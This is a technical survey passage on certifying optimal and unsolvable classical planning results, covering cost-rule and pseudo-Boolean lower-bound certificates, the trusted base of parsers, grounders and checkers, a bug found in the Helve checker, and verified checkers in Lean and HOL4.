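For the compilation, A* with LM-cut first found the optimal cost. A second run, with its own 30-minute limit, then searched the compiled task with either h^max or merge-and-shrink and wrote an unsolvability certificate. For the cost rules, a single run had to produce both the plan and the certificate, which puts them at a disadvantage. The table compares each certifying version with the ordinary planner.

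| Tasks | Method | Solved without certificate | Certificate written | Certificate confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1190, all costs 1 | compilation, h^max | 549 | 292 | 278 |
| | compilation, merge-and-shrink | 549 | 339 | 316 |
| | cost rules, blind search | 413 | 372 | 364 |
| | cost rules, h^max | 448 | 380 | 324 |
| 637, other costs | cost rules, blind search | 287 | 248 | 243 |
| | cost rules, h^max | 345 | 272 | 234 |

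Over both groups, the cost rules produced certificates for 88% of the tasks that blind search solved and 82% of those that h^max solved. The checker confirmed 98% and 86% of these certificates, respectively. The compilation produced certificates for only 53% of the solved tasks with h^max and 62% with merge-and-shrink, even though it had more time. Most losses came from the time limit, as the lights example suggests. Merge-and-shrink lost fewer tasks than h^max, which is consistent with its better detection of dead ends.

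Writing a certificate with the cost rules made the planner about ten times slower on average. The compilation with h^max was often more than a hundred times slower than the original search. With merge-and-shrink, the slowdown varied widely, and in rare cases the certifying run was faster than the search that had found the plan.

A* with h^max solved 793 tasks and blind search solved 700, but h^max produced only 558 confirmed certificates, compared with 607 for blind search. Blind search needs no subproofs, while h^max needs one for every state that it kept the search from expanding. The h^max certificates were the largest in the experiment.

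The checker confirmed 1759 of the 1903 certificates across all methods, ran out of time or memory on the other 144, and refuted none. The paper's abstract describes all certificates as successfully verified, which is true only of the checks that finished. The result is good evidence that Fast Downward's answers were right on the confirmed tasks. It is weaker evidence about optimal planners in general, because blind search and h^max are simple methods in a mature program, and bugs are more likely in complicated methods. LM-cut solved 549 of the 1190 tasks with uniform costs, but the paper gives no subproofs for it, so its answers could be certified only by compilation.

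### Heuristics that fit badly

Many of the strongest heuristics for optimal planning use abstractions. A pattern database, for example, computes all its abstract goal distances in advance, usually by searching backward from the goal, and then looks up the distance for each state it evaluates. Dold and colleagues doubt that the cost rules suit such heuristics. The h^max method writes new sets for each evaluated state, based on a computation that starts from that state. If a pattern database had to do the same, it would explore the abstract task again for every evaluation, which the precomputed distances are meant to avoid.

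The rules may allow a way around this. Let Sᵢ be the set of states whose stored distance is at least i. Goal states have distance 0, and an action of cost j lowers the stored distance by at most j, so these sets meet the conditions of the general layout. The planner could prove the bounds for all the Sᵢ once. Each evaluated state would then need only two more lines: a basic statement that it lies in the right set and an application of SC. Mugdan and colleagues do not develop or test this approach, and it would still depend on compact BDDs, which are not always available for merge-and-shrink. Dold and colleagues do share one proof across all states in their own certificates, which consist of pseudo-Boolean constraints.

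*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) proves a heuristic admissible once for a whole domain, so no run needs a certificate for it. A language model writes the heuristic and the proof in Lean, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. The proof shows that, for all reachable states, the estimate is 0 in goal states and no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. The sets Sᵢ above must meet the same conditions. The search and the translation into concrete actions also have machine-checked proofs. LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition tasks and 67 of 270 tasks from new domains. Scorpion, a leading optimal planner without such proofs, solved 221 and 51. LeanPlan requires a separate heuristic for each domain, supports only actions of cost 1, and does not certify that a task is unsolvable.

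Partial-order reduction is a problem for optimality certificates, as it was for unsolvability certificates. A search that skips redundant actions never generates some successors of the states it expands, so the basic statements about the G sets can fail. In 2026, Helmert and Schindler still listed it among the techniques that no one had yet managed to certify efficiently.

Cost partitioning is perhaps the most important technique that the rules handle badly. A planner often has several heuristics that each capture a different part of the task. It can always use the highest estimate, and the cost rules support this because the proof needs only the subproof for the best heuristic in each state. Adding the estimates would usually give a much higher bound, but the sum is not admissible if two heuristics count the same action. Cost partitioning makes the sum admissible by dividing each action's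 cost among the heuristics so that the shares add up to no more than the original cost.

In the lights example, suppose 20 heuristics each look at only one light. Each gives an estimate of 1, so their maximum is also 1. If each heuristic is assigned the full cost of its own switch and none of the cost of the other switches, the estimates add up to 20, the exact cost.

None of the six rules can add two bounds for the same state. The statement gc(S) ≥ x always refers to the full action costs, so the system cannot express a bound that holds under one heuristic's share of the costs. The planner could instead define Sᵢ as the set of states whose summed estimate is at least i, which gives the 85-line proof for the lights. But a BDD for such a set has to keep track of a running total, and it can become exponentially large if the estimates take many different values. A single linear inequality over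 0/1 variables could express the same condition.

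## Proving a plan optimal with pseudo-Boolean constraints

In the lights task, every action adds 1 to the cost and turns on at most one light. The cost spent so far is therefore never below the number of lights that are on:

cost ≥ light₁ + light₂ + … + light₂₀

Here lightᵢ is 1 if light i is on and 0 otherwise. When all the lights are on, the inequality gives cost ≥ 20, so every plan costs at least 20. The cost rules of the previous section needed 20 sets of states and 85 lines to prove the same bound.

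Dold and colleagues build their certificates from inequalities of this kind. A lower-bound certificate proves that no plan costs less than a given bound B. The certificates use the format of VeriPB, a proof checker that researchers had already used for other optimisation problems, such as constraint programming. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes CakePB, VeriPB's formally verified backend.

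### Inequalities over 0/1 variables

A pseudo-Boolean constraint is a linear inequality with integer coefficients over variables that are 0 (false) or 1 (true). Its standard form is

a₁ℓ₁ + a₂ℓ₂ + … + aₙℓₙ ≥ A

Each ℓᵢ is a variable x or its negation ¬x, which has the value 1 − x. The coefficients aᵢ and the threshold A are non-negative integers. For example, 2x + y + z ≥ 2 holds if x is true or if y and z are both true. Expressing this constraint in clauses takes two, x ∨ y and x ∨ z. Every clause is also a pseudo-Boolean constraint. For instance, x ∨ ¬y is x + ¬y ≥ 1.

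A proof starts from a set of constraints and adds new ones, using the following steps:

| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal axiom | States that a literal is at least 0 | x ≥ 0 |
| Linear combination | Multiplies two constraints by non-negative integers and adds them | x + y ≥ 1 and ¬y + z ≥ 1 give x + z ≥ 1, because y + ¬y = 1 |
| Division | Divides all the numbers by a positive integer and rounds up | 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3 gives x + y + z ≥ 2 |
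| Saturation | Lowers every coefficient above the threshold to the threshold | 5x + y ≥ 2 gives 2x + y ≥ 2 |
| Reverse unit propagation (RUP) | Assumes that the new constraint is false and follows forced values to a contradiction | 2x + y + z ≥ 2 gives x + y ≥ 1, because with x = y = 0 the sum is at most 1 |
| Reification | Introduces a new variable for the truth value of a constraint | r ⇔ x + y ≥ 2 makes r true exactly if x and y are both true |

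The cutting planes proof system consists of four rules: literal axioms, linear combination, division and saturation. RUP works as it does for SAT solvers, except that one constraint can force the values of several variables at once. For example, 3x + 2y + z ≥ 5 forces both x and y to be true. Cutting planes can derive everything that RUP can, but a single RUP step often replaces a long derivation.

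RUP can miss consequences of the constraints, even in simple arithmetic. Suppose N and N′ are three-bit numbers with N ≥ 3 and N′ − N = 3, so N′ ≥ 6. To show this by RUP, the checker assumes N′ ≤ 5, but no single inequality forces any bit, so it finds no contradiction. A linear combination proves the bound in one step by adding N ≥ 3 and N′ − N ≥ 3.

Reification is shorthand for two ordinary constraints. For example, r ⇔ x + y ≥ 2 stands for 2¬r + x + y ≥ 2, which requires x and y to be true if r is true, and r + ¬x + ¬y ≥ 1, which requires r to be true if both x and y are. Later definitions can use r like any other variable, so a planner can describe a complicated set of states step by step, as a circuit whose gates are pseudo-Boolean constraints.

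### A counter in binary

Suppose we add a fifth action to the valve task, force-open-B, with which an operator overrides the interlock. It requires closedB, adds openB, deletes closedB and costs 9. The other four actions still cost 1 each. The plan open-A, force-open-B now reaches the forbidden state {openA, openB} at cost 10, so no unsolvability certificate can exist. A lower-bound certificate can instead prove that reaching this state costs at least 10.

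The proof is about pairs of a state and the cost spent to reach it. Dold and colleagues write this cost in binary, using the variables c₀, c₁ and so on up to c_k, where k is log₂ B rounded up. For B = 10, these are c₀ to c₄, and

cost = c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ + 8c₃ + 16c₄.

As in the tests for inductive certificates, primed copies of the variables describe the situation after an action, but here the variables include the cost variables. The rest of the encoding consists of reifications, which the table shows for the valve task.

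| Variable | Meaning | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| r_I | The state is the initial state | ⇔ ¬openA + closedA + ¬openB + closedB ≥ 4 |
| r_G | The state is a goal state | ⇔ openA + openB ≥ 2 |
| cost≥k | The cost so far is at least k | ⇔ c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ + 8c₃ + 16c₄ ≥ k |
| Δ=k | The cost rises by k | ⇔ cost′ − cost = k |
| eq_v | Variable v keeps its value | ⇔ v = v′ |
| r_force | force-open-B leads from the state and cost to the primed ones | ⇒ Δ=9 + closedB + openB′ + ¬closedB′ + eq_openA + eq_closedA + ¬cost′≥10 ≥ 7 |
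| r_T | Some action takes place | ⇔ the sum of the five action variables ≥ 1 |

The constraint for force-open-B has seven terms and a threshold of 7, so if r_force is true, all seven terms must be true. The first six cover the action's cost, its precondition, its two effects and the two variables it does not change. The last term, ¬cost′≥10, excludes steps that bring the total cost to 10 or more. The proof can ignore these steps because no plan that costs less than 10 contains them. The other four actions have constraints of the same form.

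The counter is binary, so large costs do not inflate the encoding as they do in the compilation method. A bound of 1,000,000 needs only 21 cost variables, 21 primed copies and one constraint per action. The planner defines a threshold variable cost≥k only for values of k that appear in the proof.

### Three proofs about one invariant

A lower-bound certificate contains a circuit whose output variable, r_φ, is true for certain pairs of state and cost. This set of pairs is the invariant. The circuit can use the task's variables, the cost variables and its own earlier gates. The certificate also contains three proofs:

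- **Initial state:** if r_I is true and the cost is 0, then r_φ is true.
- **Inductivity:** if r_φ and r_T are true, then r′_φ is true, where r′_φ is the output of a copy of the circuit for the primed variables.
- **Goal:** if r_G and r_φ are true, then the cost is at least B.

Soundness follows as for an inductive certificate, with pairs of state and cost in place of states. Suppose a plan costs less than B. Its accumulated cost stays below B throughout, so the encoding allows every step. The initial state and inductivity proofs then imply that the invariant contains every pair the plan passes through, including the final one. The final state is a goal state, so the goal proof implies a cost of at least B, a contradiction. Traytel (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove this soundness theorem in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*.

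Conversely, if every plan costs at least B, the set of all reachable pairs of state and cost satisfies the three conditions. In the slides for their conference talk on *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Planning* (2025), Dold, Helmert and colleagues compare the invariant to the separating set in an unsolvability certificate. Both contain the start, and no action leads out of either, but the invariant may contain goal states as long as their cost is at least B.

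A pseudo-Boolean certificate can use any circuit, whereas the earlier certificates restrict the planner to BDDs, Horn formulas and similar forms. However, the planner has to write out the reasoning in steps that VeriPB can check. This is easy for some sets. For example, each of the twelve checks for the original valve formula takes a single RUP step, because unit propagation always finds the contradiction in an unsatisfiable Horn formula.

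### The forbidden state at cost 10

For the valve task with five actions, the following invariant proves the bound of 10:

1. Valve A is not both open and closed: ¬openA + ¬closedA ≥ 1.
2. Valve B is not both open and closed: ¬openB + ¬closedB ≥ 1.
3. If valve A is open, the cost is at least 1, and if both valves are open, it is at least 10.

A single inequality expresses the cost condition:

cost + 10·¬openA + 9·¬openB ≥ 10

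If both valves are open, the last two terms on the left are 0 and the cost must be at least 10. If only valve A is open, the term for valve B contributes 9 and the cost must be at least 1. If valve A is not open, its term contributes 10 and the inequality holds for any cost. The circuit has one gate for each of the three constraints and an output gate that is true if all three hold.

The initial state proof is simple, because both valves are closed and neither is open. For the goal proof, both valves are open in every goal state, so the cost condition gives cost ≥ 10. For inductivity, every action preserves the two conditions that rule out a valve being both open and closed, because an action that adds one of a valve's variables deletes the other. The table shows the inductivity check for the cost condition.

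| Action | Why the cost condition holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| open-A | closedB was true, so valve B was not open and stays that way. The cost only has to be at least 1, and the action adds 1. |
| open-B | closedA was true, so valve A was not open and stays that way. The condition holds at any cost. |
| close-A | Valve A is no longer open. The condition holds at any cost. |
| close-B | Valve B is no longer open. The cost only has to be at least 1, and the action adds 1. |
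| force-open-B | If valve A is open, the cost was at least 1 and rises by 9 to at least 10. If not, the condition holds at any cost. |

The proof for force-open-B does not need separate cases for valve A. The action requires closedB, so valve B was not open and its term contributed 9. The cost condition therefore gives cost + 10·¬openA ≥ 1. Adding cost′ − cost ≥ 9 yields cost′ + 10·¬openA ≥ 10. Since the action does not change openA, the cost condition holds in the successor state. If the action cost only 8, the right-hand side would be 9 instead of 10 and the proof would fail, as it should, because the plan would then cost 9.

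Together with a validated plan of cost 10, the certificate shows that the minimum cost of reaching the forbidden state is 10. Of the 160 pairs with a cost below 10, the invariant contains 78, but only 15 are reachable.

### Unsolvability as a large bound

Lower-bound certificates can also prove that a task has no plan. A solvable task with n variables has a plan with at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions. If no action costs more than m, this plan costs at most (2ⁿ − 1)·m. A certificate for any higher bound therefore proves that the task is unsolvable. The bound is huge, but it has only about n + log₂ m binary digits.

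The original valve task, without force-open-B, has four variables, and each of its actions costs 1. A certificate for B = 16 therefore proves it unsolvable. The interlock clause, the A clause and the B clause describe a suitable invariant that does not involve cost. The goal proof succeeds because no goal state satisfies the interlock clause.

Linear inequalities might also handle dead-end potentials, the method from the Aidos planner that Eriksson could not certify in 2019. If a state's potential is a weighted sum of the task's variables, a single pseudo-Boolean constraint describes the states whose potential is at most that of the initial state. Dold and colleagues do not work out this case.

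### What A* logs

A planner that writes the proof during its search has no value for the bound B until it finds a plan. Dold and colleagues solve this with placeholder variables for thresholds such as B − 3. When the search ends, the planner adds the variables' definitions, setting any threshold below 0 to 0 and any threshold above B to B.

During the search, A* logs the following:

- When it expands a state s at cost g, it defines a variable that is true for the state s at any cost of at least g.
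- For each action that applies in s, it logs a short derivation showing that the action leads back into the invariant.
- When it reaches a state at cost g′ that it has already reached at a lower or equal cost g″, it logs that a cost of at least g′ is also a cost of at least g″.
- When it evaluates a state, the heuristic supplies an invariant of its own, with proofs.

At the end, the planner defines the full invariant, which contains every pair that matches an expanded state or belongs to the heuristic's invariant for a state still in the queue.

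For the five-action valve task with h^max, A* expands four states:

| State | Cost so far (g) | Estimate (h) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| {closedA, closedB} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {openA, closedB} | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| {closedA, openB} | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| {openA, openB} | 10 | 0 | 10 |

No states remain in the queue, so the invariant contains exactly these four states, each with a cost at least as high as the one in the table. From the initial state, force-open-B also leads to {closedA, openB}, at cost 9. The search has already reached this state at cost 1 using open-B, so it logs that a cost of at least 9 is also at least 1 and needs no second entry.

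The derivations for the actions use the same argument as the A* proof with the cost rules. Each successor of an expanded state is either another expanded state, which is already in the invariant, or a state still in the queue, which the heuristic's invariant covers.

### What the heuristic has to prove

If a state s remains in the queue with estimate h(s) and the search reached it at a cost of at least B − h(s), no plan through s can cost less than B. The heuristic provides an invariant that proves this. The invariant contains s at every cost of at least B − h(s), is inductive, and contains no goal state at a cost below B. It is almost the same as a lower-bound certificate, except that it starts from s with some cost already accumulated.

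For a pattern database, one invariant can cover all states. It contains a pair of a state and a cost if the cost is at least B − d, where d is the stored distance to the goal for the matching abstract state. An action of cost k raises the cost spent by exactly k and the required cost B − d by at most k, so it preserves the invariant.

In the valve task, a pattern has to keep all four variables to be of much use, as every smaller pattern gives the initial state an estimate of at most 2. With all four variables, the entries for the physically possible states are:

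| State | Distance to the goal | Condition for B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| {openA, openB} | 0 | cost ≥ 10 |
| {openA, closedB} | 9 | cost ≥ 1 |
| {closedA, closedB} | 10 | cost ≥ 0 |
| {closedA, openB} | 11 | cost ≥ 0 |

These conditions match the invariant worked out by hand. The paper's construction also includes the twelve nonsense states, but here the four rows would be enough, since no action leads from those rows to a nonsense state. The planner writes the inductivity and goal proofs once, then adds only one RUP step for each state it evaluates, to show that the shared invariant covers that state. The same approach works for other abstractions if the planner can use constraints to describe which states belong to each abstract state.

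**The h^max heuristic** needs a new invariant for each state, because it computes the cost c(v) of making each variable v true from that state. The invariant for s contains a pair if

- the cost is at least B − h(s), and
- for every variable v that is true, the cost is at least B − h(s) + c(v), with c(v) capped at h(s).

For the state {closedA, openB}, the estimate is 2. Making closedB true costs 1, making openA true costs 2, and the other two variables are already true. The invariant therefore requires a cost of at least 8, at least 9 if closedB is true, and at least 10 if openA is true. The action close-B makes closedB true and raises the cost from at least 8 to at least 9. Then open-A can make openA true, raising the cost to at least 10.

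The cost rules need a separate set for each value from 1 up to the estimate. This invariant covers all these values with one gate per variable and an output gate, so its size does not depend on how large the costs are.

### The overhead, on paper

Dold and colleagues analyse the overhead but report no experiments. They find that logging slows A* itself by at most a constant factor. Defining a variable for an expanded state takes time linear in the number of task variables, as does generating the state. Each applicable action adds a short derivation to the work of computing its successor, which the search does anyway. The argument assumes that the heuristic also writes its proofs within a constant factor of its normal running time.

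Pattern databases meet this condition. The inductivity proof considers every action in every abstract state once, as a simple construction of the database does. More efficient constructions search backward from the goal and skip abstract states that cannot reach it. For these constructions, the paper's appendix gives a version of the certificate that uses a single gate for all the skipped states. In the valve pattern, this gate would replace seven of the sixteen abstract states.

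The analysis is less favourable for h^max. Defining the invariant adds only a constant factor, but the inductivity proof can take, for each action, a number of steps linear in the total number of variables. A normal evaluation looks only at the variables that an action mentions. With 1,000 variables and 10,000 actions that each mention five variables, evaluating one state involves about 50,000 entries, whereas the proof could take on the order of ten million steps. The planner also writes these proofs for states that it later expands, including all four states in the run above, although the final invariant does not use those proofs. Writing proofs only for states still in the queue at the end would avoid this, but the planner would have to evaluate those states again.

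A constant factor can also be large. If a search expands a million states in a task with 200 variables, the state definitions alone contain about 400 million literals, because each definition has two inequalities that mention every variable. The cost rules made Fast Downward about ten times slower in experiments, but no comparable figure exists for the pseudo-Boolean certificates. The analysis also covers only writing the proofs. The paper shows that checking them takes time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate.

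In neighbouring fields, results for proof logging are encouraging, but results for proof checking are mixed. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues (2025), in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, added VeriPB proofs to two leading solvers for optimisation problems with pseudo-Boolean constraints. They report that logging and checking now perform almost as well as for SAT solvers. Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2026), in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving*, did the same for a MaxSAT solver, which tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Logging added little overhead, but checking the proofs remained a challenge. These results are only a rough guide to A*, because much of an A* log may be a long list of individual states.

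No planner that writes lower-bound certificates appears to have been released. The University of Basel's *Simon Dold* page, for the first author of the 2025 paper, lists two papers from 2026, one on certified graph colouring and the other on a type of planning heuristic.

### Adding up heuristics

The main gap in the cost rules was cost partitioning, which makes it safe to add several heuristics' estimates. Dold and colleagues conjecture that pseudo-Boolean certificates can handle it because they allow numerical reasoning at the level of single actions. They do not give a construction, but their certificates for pattern databases suggest one.

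Suppose several pattern databases share the action costs. For each database j and each of its abstract states t, let d_j(t) be the stored distance under that database's share of the costs, capped at B. Let r_t be a variable that is true if the current state matches t. The sum of all the estimates is then a linear expression, and the invariant is a single constraint:

cost + Σ_j Σ_t d_j(t)·r_t ≥ B

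An action lowers each database's distance by at most that database's share of the action's cost. The shares add up to at most the full cost, so the cost rises by at least as much as the sum of the distances falls. In a proof, the planner could derive one inequality for each database and action, then add them. It would never have to list combinations of abstract states from different databases. For the 20 lights, with one database per light, this means 20 databases with two abstract states each and 20 actions, or 800 small cases. The constraint becomes

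cost + ¬light₁ + ¬light₂ + … + ¬light₂₀ ≥ 20,

which is the inequality from the start of this section in standard form.

Fractional cost shares would need scaling to whole numbers. How often the planner needs a new invariant matters more. If it divides the costs differently for every state, it has to prove inductivity for every state, as with h^max. Saturated cost partitioning avoids this if the planner fixes the division in advance. It goes through the heuristics in order, gives each one only as much of the cost as it needs to keep its estimates, and passes the rest on. According to the abstract of a 2018 doctoral thesis in the University of Basel's *Completed Theses*, the strongest heuristics come from using several such orders and taking the highest estimate. Each order would then need one invariant, which all the states evaluated with it could share.

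## What must be trusted when a certificate is accepted

Planners have become so complex that, as Eriksson observes, it is nearly impossible to formally analyze whether their answers are correct. A certificate makes that analysis unnecessary, because a correct checker accepts it only if its claim is true, however the planner arrived at it. The planner is therefore not part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct to guarantee that an accepted certificate's claim is true.

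Several other programs are part of it. In the valve task with force-open-B, opening valve A and then forcing valve B open reaches the forbidden state, so nobody should be able to certify this task as unsolvable. Any one of the following errors would hide the plan and make such a certificate possible:

| Link | Job | An error that would hide the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Reads the PDDL text | It reads force-open-B as also requiring closedA |
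| Grounder | Turns action templates into concrete actions | It leaves out force-open-B |
| Task file | Lists variables and actions for the checker | It gives the goal as openA and closedA instead of openA and openB |
| Encoding | Translates the task into constraints or automata, if the certificate needs them | It leaves force-open-B out of the possible steps |
| Checker | Tests the certificate | It accepts a false statement |
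| Proof assistant | Confirms that the checker is correct | Its definition of a plan differs from the one in PDDL |

The compiler, the operating system and the hardware also belong to the trusted base, as they do for any program.

Errors that create plans are less dangerous than errors that remove them. Suppose the grounder omitted the effect of open-A that deletes closedA. In the original task with four actions, the planner would then report open-A followed by open-B as a plan. A validator that works from the PDDL file would reject this plan, because valve A is no longer closed after the first step. This check does not catch errors that remove plans. Such errors make the task easier to certify, and every later program works correctly on the wrong task.

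### From the PDDL file to the concrete actions

According to Nicodemus, the existing checkers for inductive certificates, dead-state proofs and cost rules all take as input a STRIPS description that Fast Downward produces by parsing the PDDL file and grounding the task. Most certifying planners use the same front end, so it remains in the trusted base, and an error in it affects both the planner and the checker.

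The STRIPS file identifies variables by number. For the valve task, it could list openA, closedA, openB and closedB as variables 0 to 3, and the goal as 0 and 2. If the program wrote 0 and 1 instead, the goal would require valve A to be both open and closed. The single clause ¬openA ∨ ¬closedA would then be a valid inductive certificate, whatever force-open-B does. The file also contains the variables' names, so a person could spot the mistake in a task of this size, but not in one with thousands of actions.

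Grounding is the harder step. With 100 objects, an action template with four parameters has 100 million possible instances, so practical grounders generate only those that might become applicable. Leaving out the rest is itself an unsolvability claim, because it asserts that no reachable state satisfies the preconditions of any omitted action. The usual justification is the kind of inductive set that h^max uses for dead ends, which contains the states where every variable that the delete relaxation never makes true is false. Every omitted action requires one of these variables to be true. A checker could easily confirm this for one omitted action, but to confirm it for 100 million, it would have to reason about the templates directly.

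Plan validation avoids this problem because a plan names its actions and the objects they apply to. The validator has to instantiate only those actions, whereas a proof of unsolvability depends on every ground action of the task. The validator that Abdulaziz and Lammich built in 2018 takes a PDDL task and a plan and decides whether the plan is valid, and its grounder has a machine-checked correctness proof in Isabelle/HOL. Nicodemus considers reusing that grounder for unsolvability certificates but expects it would be hard to integrate into a checker written in Lean.

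Their work also showed why a verified validator is useful. According to the reading list for Eriksson and colleagues' 2020 tutorial, it exposed remaining bugs in both VAL and INVAL, though only in fringe cases. INVAL contained errors even though it was designed to be simple. Agreement between the two programs is therefore good evidence that an ordinary plan is valid, but weaker evidence for tasks that use unusual combinations of PDDL features.

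An optimality claim depends on the plan validator as much as on the lower bound. In the valve task with force-open-B, a proof that every plan costs at least 9 is correct, although the minimum is 10. If a faulty validator accepted force-open-B alone as a plan, the action's cost of 9 would match the bound, and the two results together would appear to prove that the optimal cost is 9.

### Certified grounding outside planning

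A grounder could also output a proof of each translation for a checker to verify. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues, 2026) does this for first-order logic, whose formulas can quantify over objects. Its framework, CertiFOX, consists of a grounder, a proof format and an independent checker.

The grounder takes a set of first-order sentences and a list of known facts about finitely many objects, and produces a list of clauses for a SAT solver. For example, an interlock rule for any number of valves could be "for every valve x and every other valve y, x is not open or y is not open". The condition that x and y are different valves is a guard, which the grounder can evaluate from the known facts. For two valves, the sentence becomes two equivalent clauses that differ only in order, and for 50 valves it becomes 2,450 clauses.

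For each step, the grounder logs the rule it applied and the position in the formula where it applied it. One rule replaces a quantifier with the instances that satisfy its guard, another splits a conjunction into separate formulas, and others fill in known facts and simplify. The checker replays these steps and compares the result with the grounder's output symbol by symbol. Each rule preserves the solutions that are compatible with the known facts, so if the result matches the output, the clauses mean the same as the original sentences.

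Van Caudenberg and colleagues gave each tool one hour and 8 GiB of memory on each of 515 problem instances. Their grounder handled 505 of them, and logging the proof added very little time, though some proofs were millions of lines long. Clingo, an established system for a related language, was faster on every benchmark but failed on 32 instances, mostly for lack of memory. Checking usually took no more than two to three times as long as grounding. The checker ran out of memory on 66 of the 505 proofs and out of time on 3, so it confirmed at most 436.

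CertiFOX does not read PDDL, and adapting it would take more than a new parser. Its guards may refer only to facts that are fixed from the start. In planning, these are the facts that no action changes, such as which object is a valve. A planner's grounder also leaves out actions because of facts that do change. An inductive argument justifies this, but CertiFOX has no proof rule for it. The checker is not formally verified, and the arguments for its rules are informal, but it was kept simple so that someone could verify it later.

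### A checker that accepted a false statement

Helve, the C++ program that checks dead-state proofs and cost-rule proofs, has no correctness proof. Nicodemus found a critical bug in Helve while writing a verified replacement.

The bug was in the check of basic statement B5, which has the form A ⊆ A′ for sets of actions A and A′. The program should load both sets and look for each action of A in A′, but a wrong variable name made it load A′ twice. It therefore tested whether A′ ⊆ A′, which is always true, and accepted every B5 statement.

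This one mistake is enough to "prove" solvable tasks unsolvable. Nicodemus gives a derivation that works in principle for any task whose initial state is not a goal state. Helve would reject that derivation because it does not allow certain statements to consist only of built-in sets such as {I}. However, a planner can adapt the derivation to a particular task. The version below uses the original valve task with the goal {openB}, which open-B reaches in one step. X is a BDD that describes only the initial state.

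| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ is dead | ED |
| 2 | X[{close-A}] ⊆ X ∪ ∅ | Basic statement, true because close-A does not apply in X |
| 3 | The set of all actions ⊆ {close-A} | B5, **false** |
| 4 | X[A] ⊆ X ∪ ∅ | Lines 2 and 3: what holds for a set of actions holds for its subsets |
| 5 | X ∩ Goals ⊆ ∅ | Basic statement |
| 6 | X ∩ Goals is dead | SD with lines 5 and 1 |
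| 7 | X is dead | PG with lines 4, 1 and 6 |
| 8 | {I} ⊆ X | Basic statement |
| 9 | {I} is dead | SD with lines 8 and 7 |
| 10 | The task is unsolvable | CI with line 9 |

Every line except the third is correct or follows from earlier lines.

Nicodemus expects that unexpected results would have exposed the bug relatively quickly, but this seems optimistic because a checker that wrongly accepts a proof produces the expected result. Nobody would notice the error without already knowing that the task has a plan. Wrongly rejected proofs are easier to notice, as in the two domains where Eriksson and colleagues had to investigate rejections.

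The bug casts little doubt on the experiments in earlier sections, because it matters only if a planner writes a false inclusion between sets of actions, and nothing suggests that one did. But a version of Helve with this bug could not have detected such an inclusion.

### A checker with a proof of its own

Nicodemus's replacement is written in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. When its main function accepts a certificate, it returns a proof that each line is valid. A general theorem then turns that proof into one that the task is unsolvable. A mix-up like the one in Helve would have left the B5 test without a correctness proof, and Lean would have reported that the proof was missing.

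The design also reduces how much a sceptical reader has to inspect. The project had 6,281 lines of code in January 2026, compared with 7,866 for Helve. Only 411 of the project's lines determine whether the final theorem means what it should. They define planning tasks and unsolvability, parse the STRIPS file and run the validator. Lean checks the rest. The parser is among the 411 lines because no theorem covers it. Proving it correct would require a definition of what the text in the file means, and the reader would have to trust that definition instead.

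The program stores states as bit strings for speed, whereas the theorems are about mathematical sets of variables. The definitions have to connect the two. A short conversion function does this, and an error in it would make the theorem true of a different task from the one in the file.

The thesis describes an unfinished program. It could check the rules that combine earlier lines, and its tests for most of the basic statements were proved correct, assuming that the underlying operations on BDDs, Horn formulas and explicit lists were correct. But Nicodemus had not yet written those operations, the parsers for these sets, or the test that compares two different representations, so the program could not check a real certificate. When it reached a missing operation, it stopped with an error and accepted nothing.

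The project's package description, *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, calls the program implemented and formally verified. But the online documentation page *Validator.StateSetFormalism.Formula* explains that the file specifies what operations on formulas should do without implementing them. The *validator* entry in Reservoir, the Lean package index, lists a separate BDD library among the dependencies of version 0.1.0. This suggests that the missing parts are being developed, but does not show that they are complete. The project has established that the rules are sound and complete, and that a checker of this design is correct if its set operations meet their specifications.

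### Checkers for pseudo-Boolean proofs

Lower-bound certificates do not need their own checker, because VeriPB can check their proofs. Dold, Schindler and colleagues had already proposed VeriPB for unsolvable tasks in *Verifying Unsolvability in Classical Planning with VeriPB* (2024). VeriPB is unverified, but it can rewrite a proof in simpler steps for CakePB, its verified backend. CakePB has a correctness proof in HOL4, another proof assistant. It is written in CakeML, whose compiler is also verified, so the guarantee extends to the machine code. A bug in VeriPB can then cause a correct proof to fail, but it cannot make CakePB accept a wrong one.

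In January 2026, Nicodemus noted that supporting these certificates in Lean would probably require a new verified pseudo-Boolean checker. A month later, *PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) presented a way to bring VeriPB proofs into Lean. PBLean contains a checking function with a Lean proof that whatever it accepts is true, and runs this function as compiled code. This avoids turning every step into a Lean proof, which runs out of memory on long proofs, but it makes the result depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, the small program that checks proofs.

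Szeider reports that PBLean handles proofs with tens of thousands of steps. That would be enough for small planning tasks, but a proof for an A* search that expands a million states needs far more. PBLean's advantage over CakePB is that it produces a Lean theorem instead of a verdict. Other Lean proofs can build on that theorem, including a proof that the constraints describe the planning task correctly.

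That last proof is needed because a pseudo-Boolean checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from the constraints it receives, not that those constraints encode the planning task correctly. If the encoding of the valve task left force-open-B out of the list of possible steps, VeriPB and CakePB would both correctly accept a proof that the forbidden state is unreachable. An encoding from the planner therefore can't be used unchecked, and a trusted program has to write it from the task.

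### When language models write the proof

The theory behind that encoding has a machine-checked proof, which Traytel published in June 2026 in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of Isabelle proofs. It shows that lower-bound certificates are sound and that a suitable record of a finished A* run yields a valid certificate. It also covers the certificates for h^max and for pattern databases, including the more efficient version from the appendix of Dold and colleagues.

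Language models wrote most of this formalisation. Traytel interactively steered Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash for the part up to the soundness theorem. Claude Fable 5 produced the rest with little interaction.

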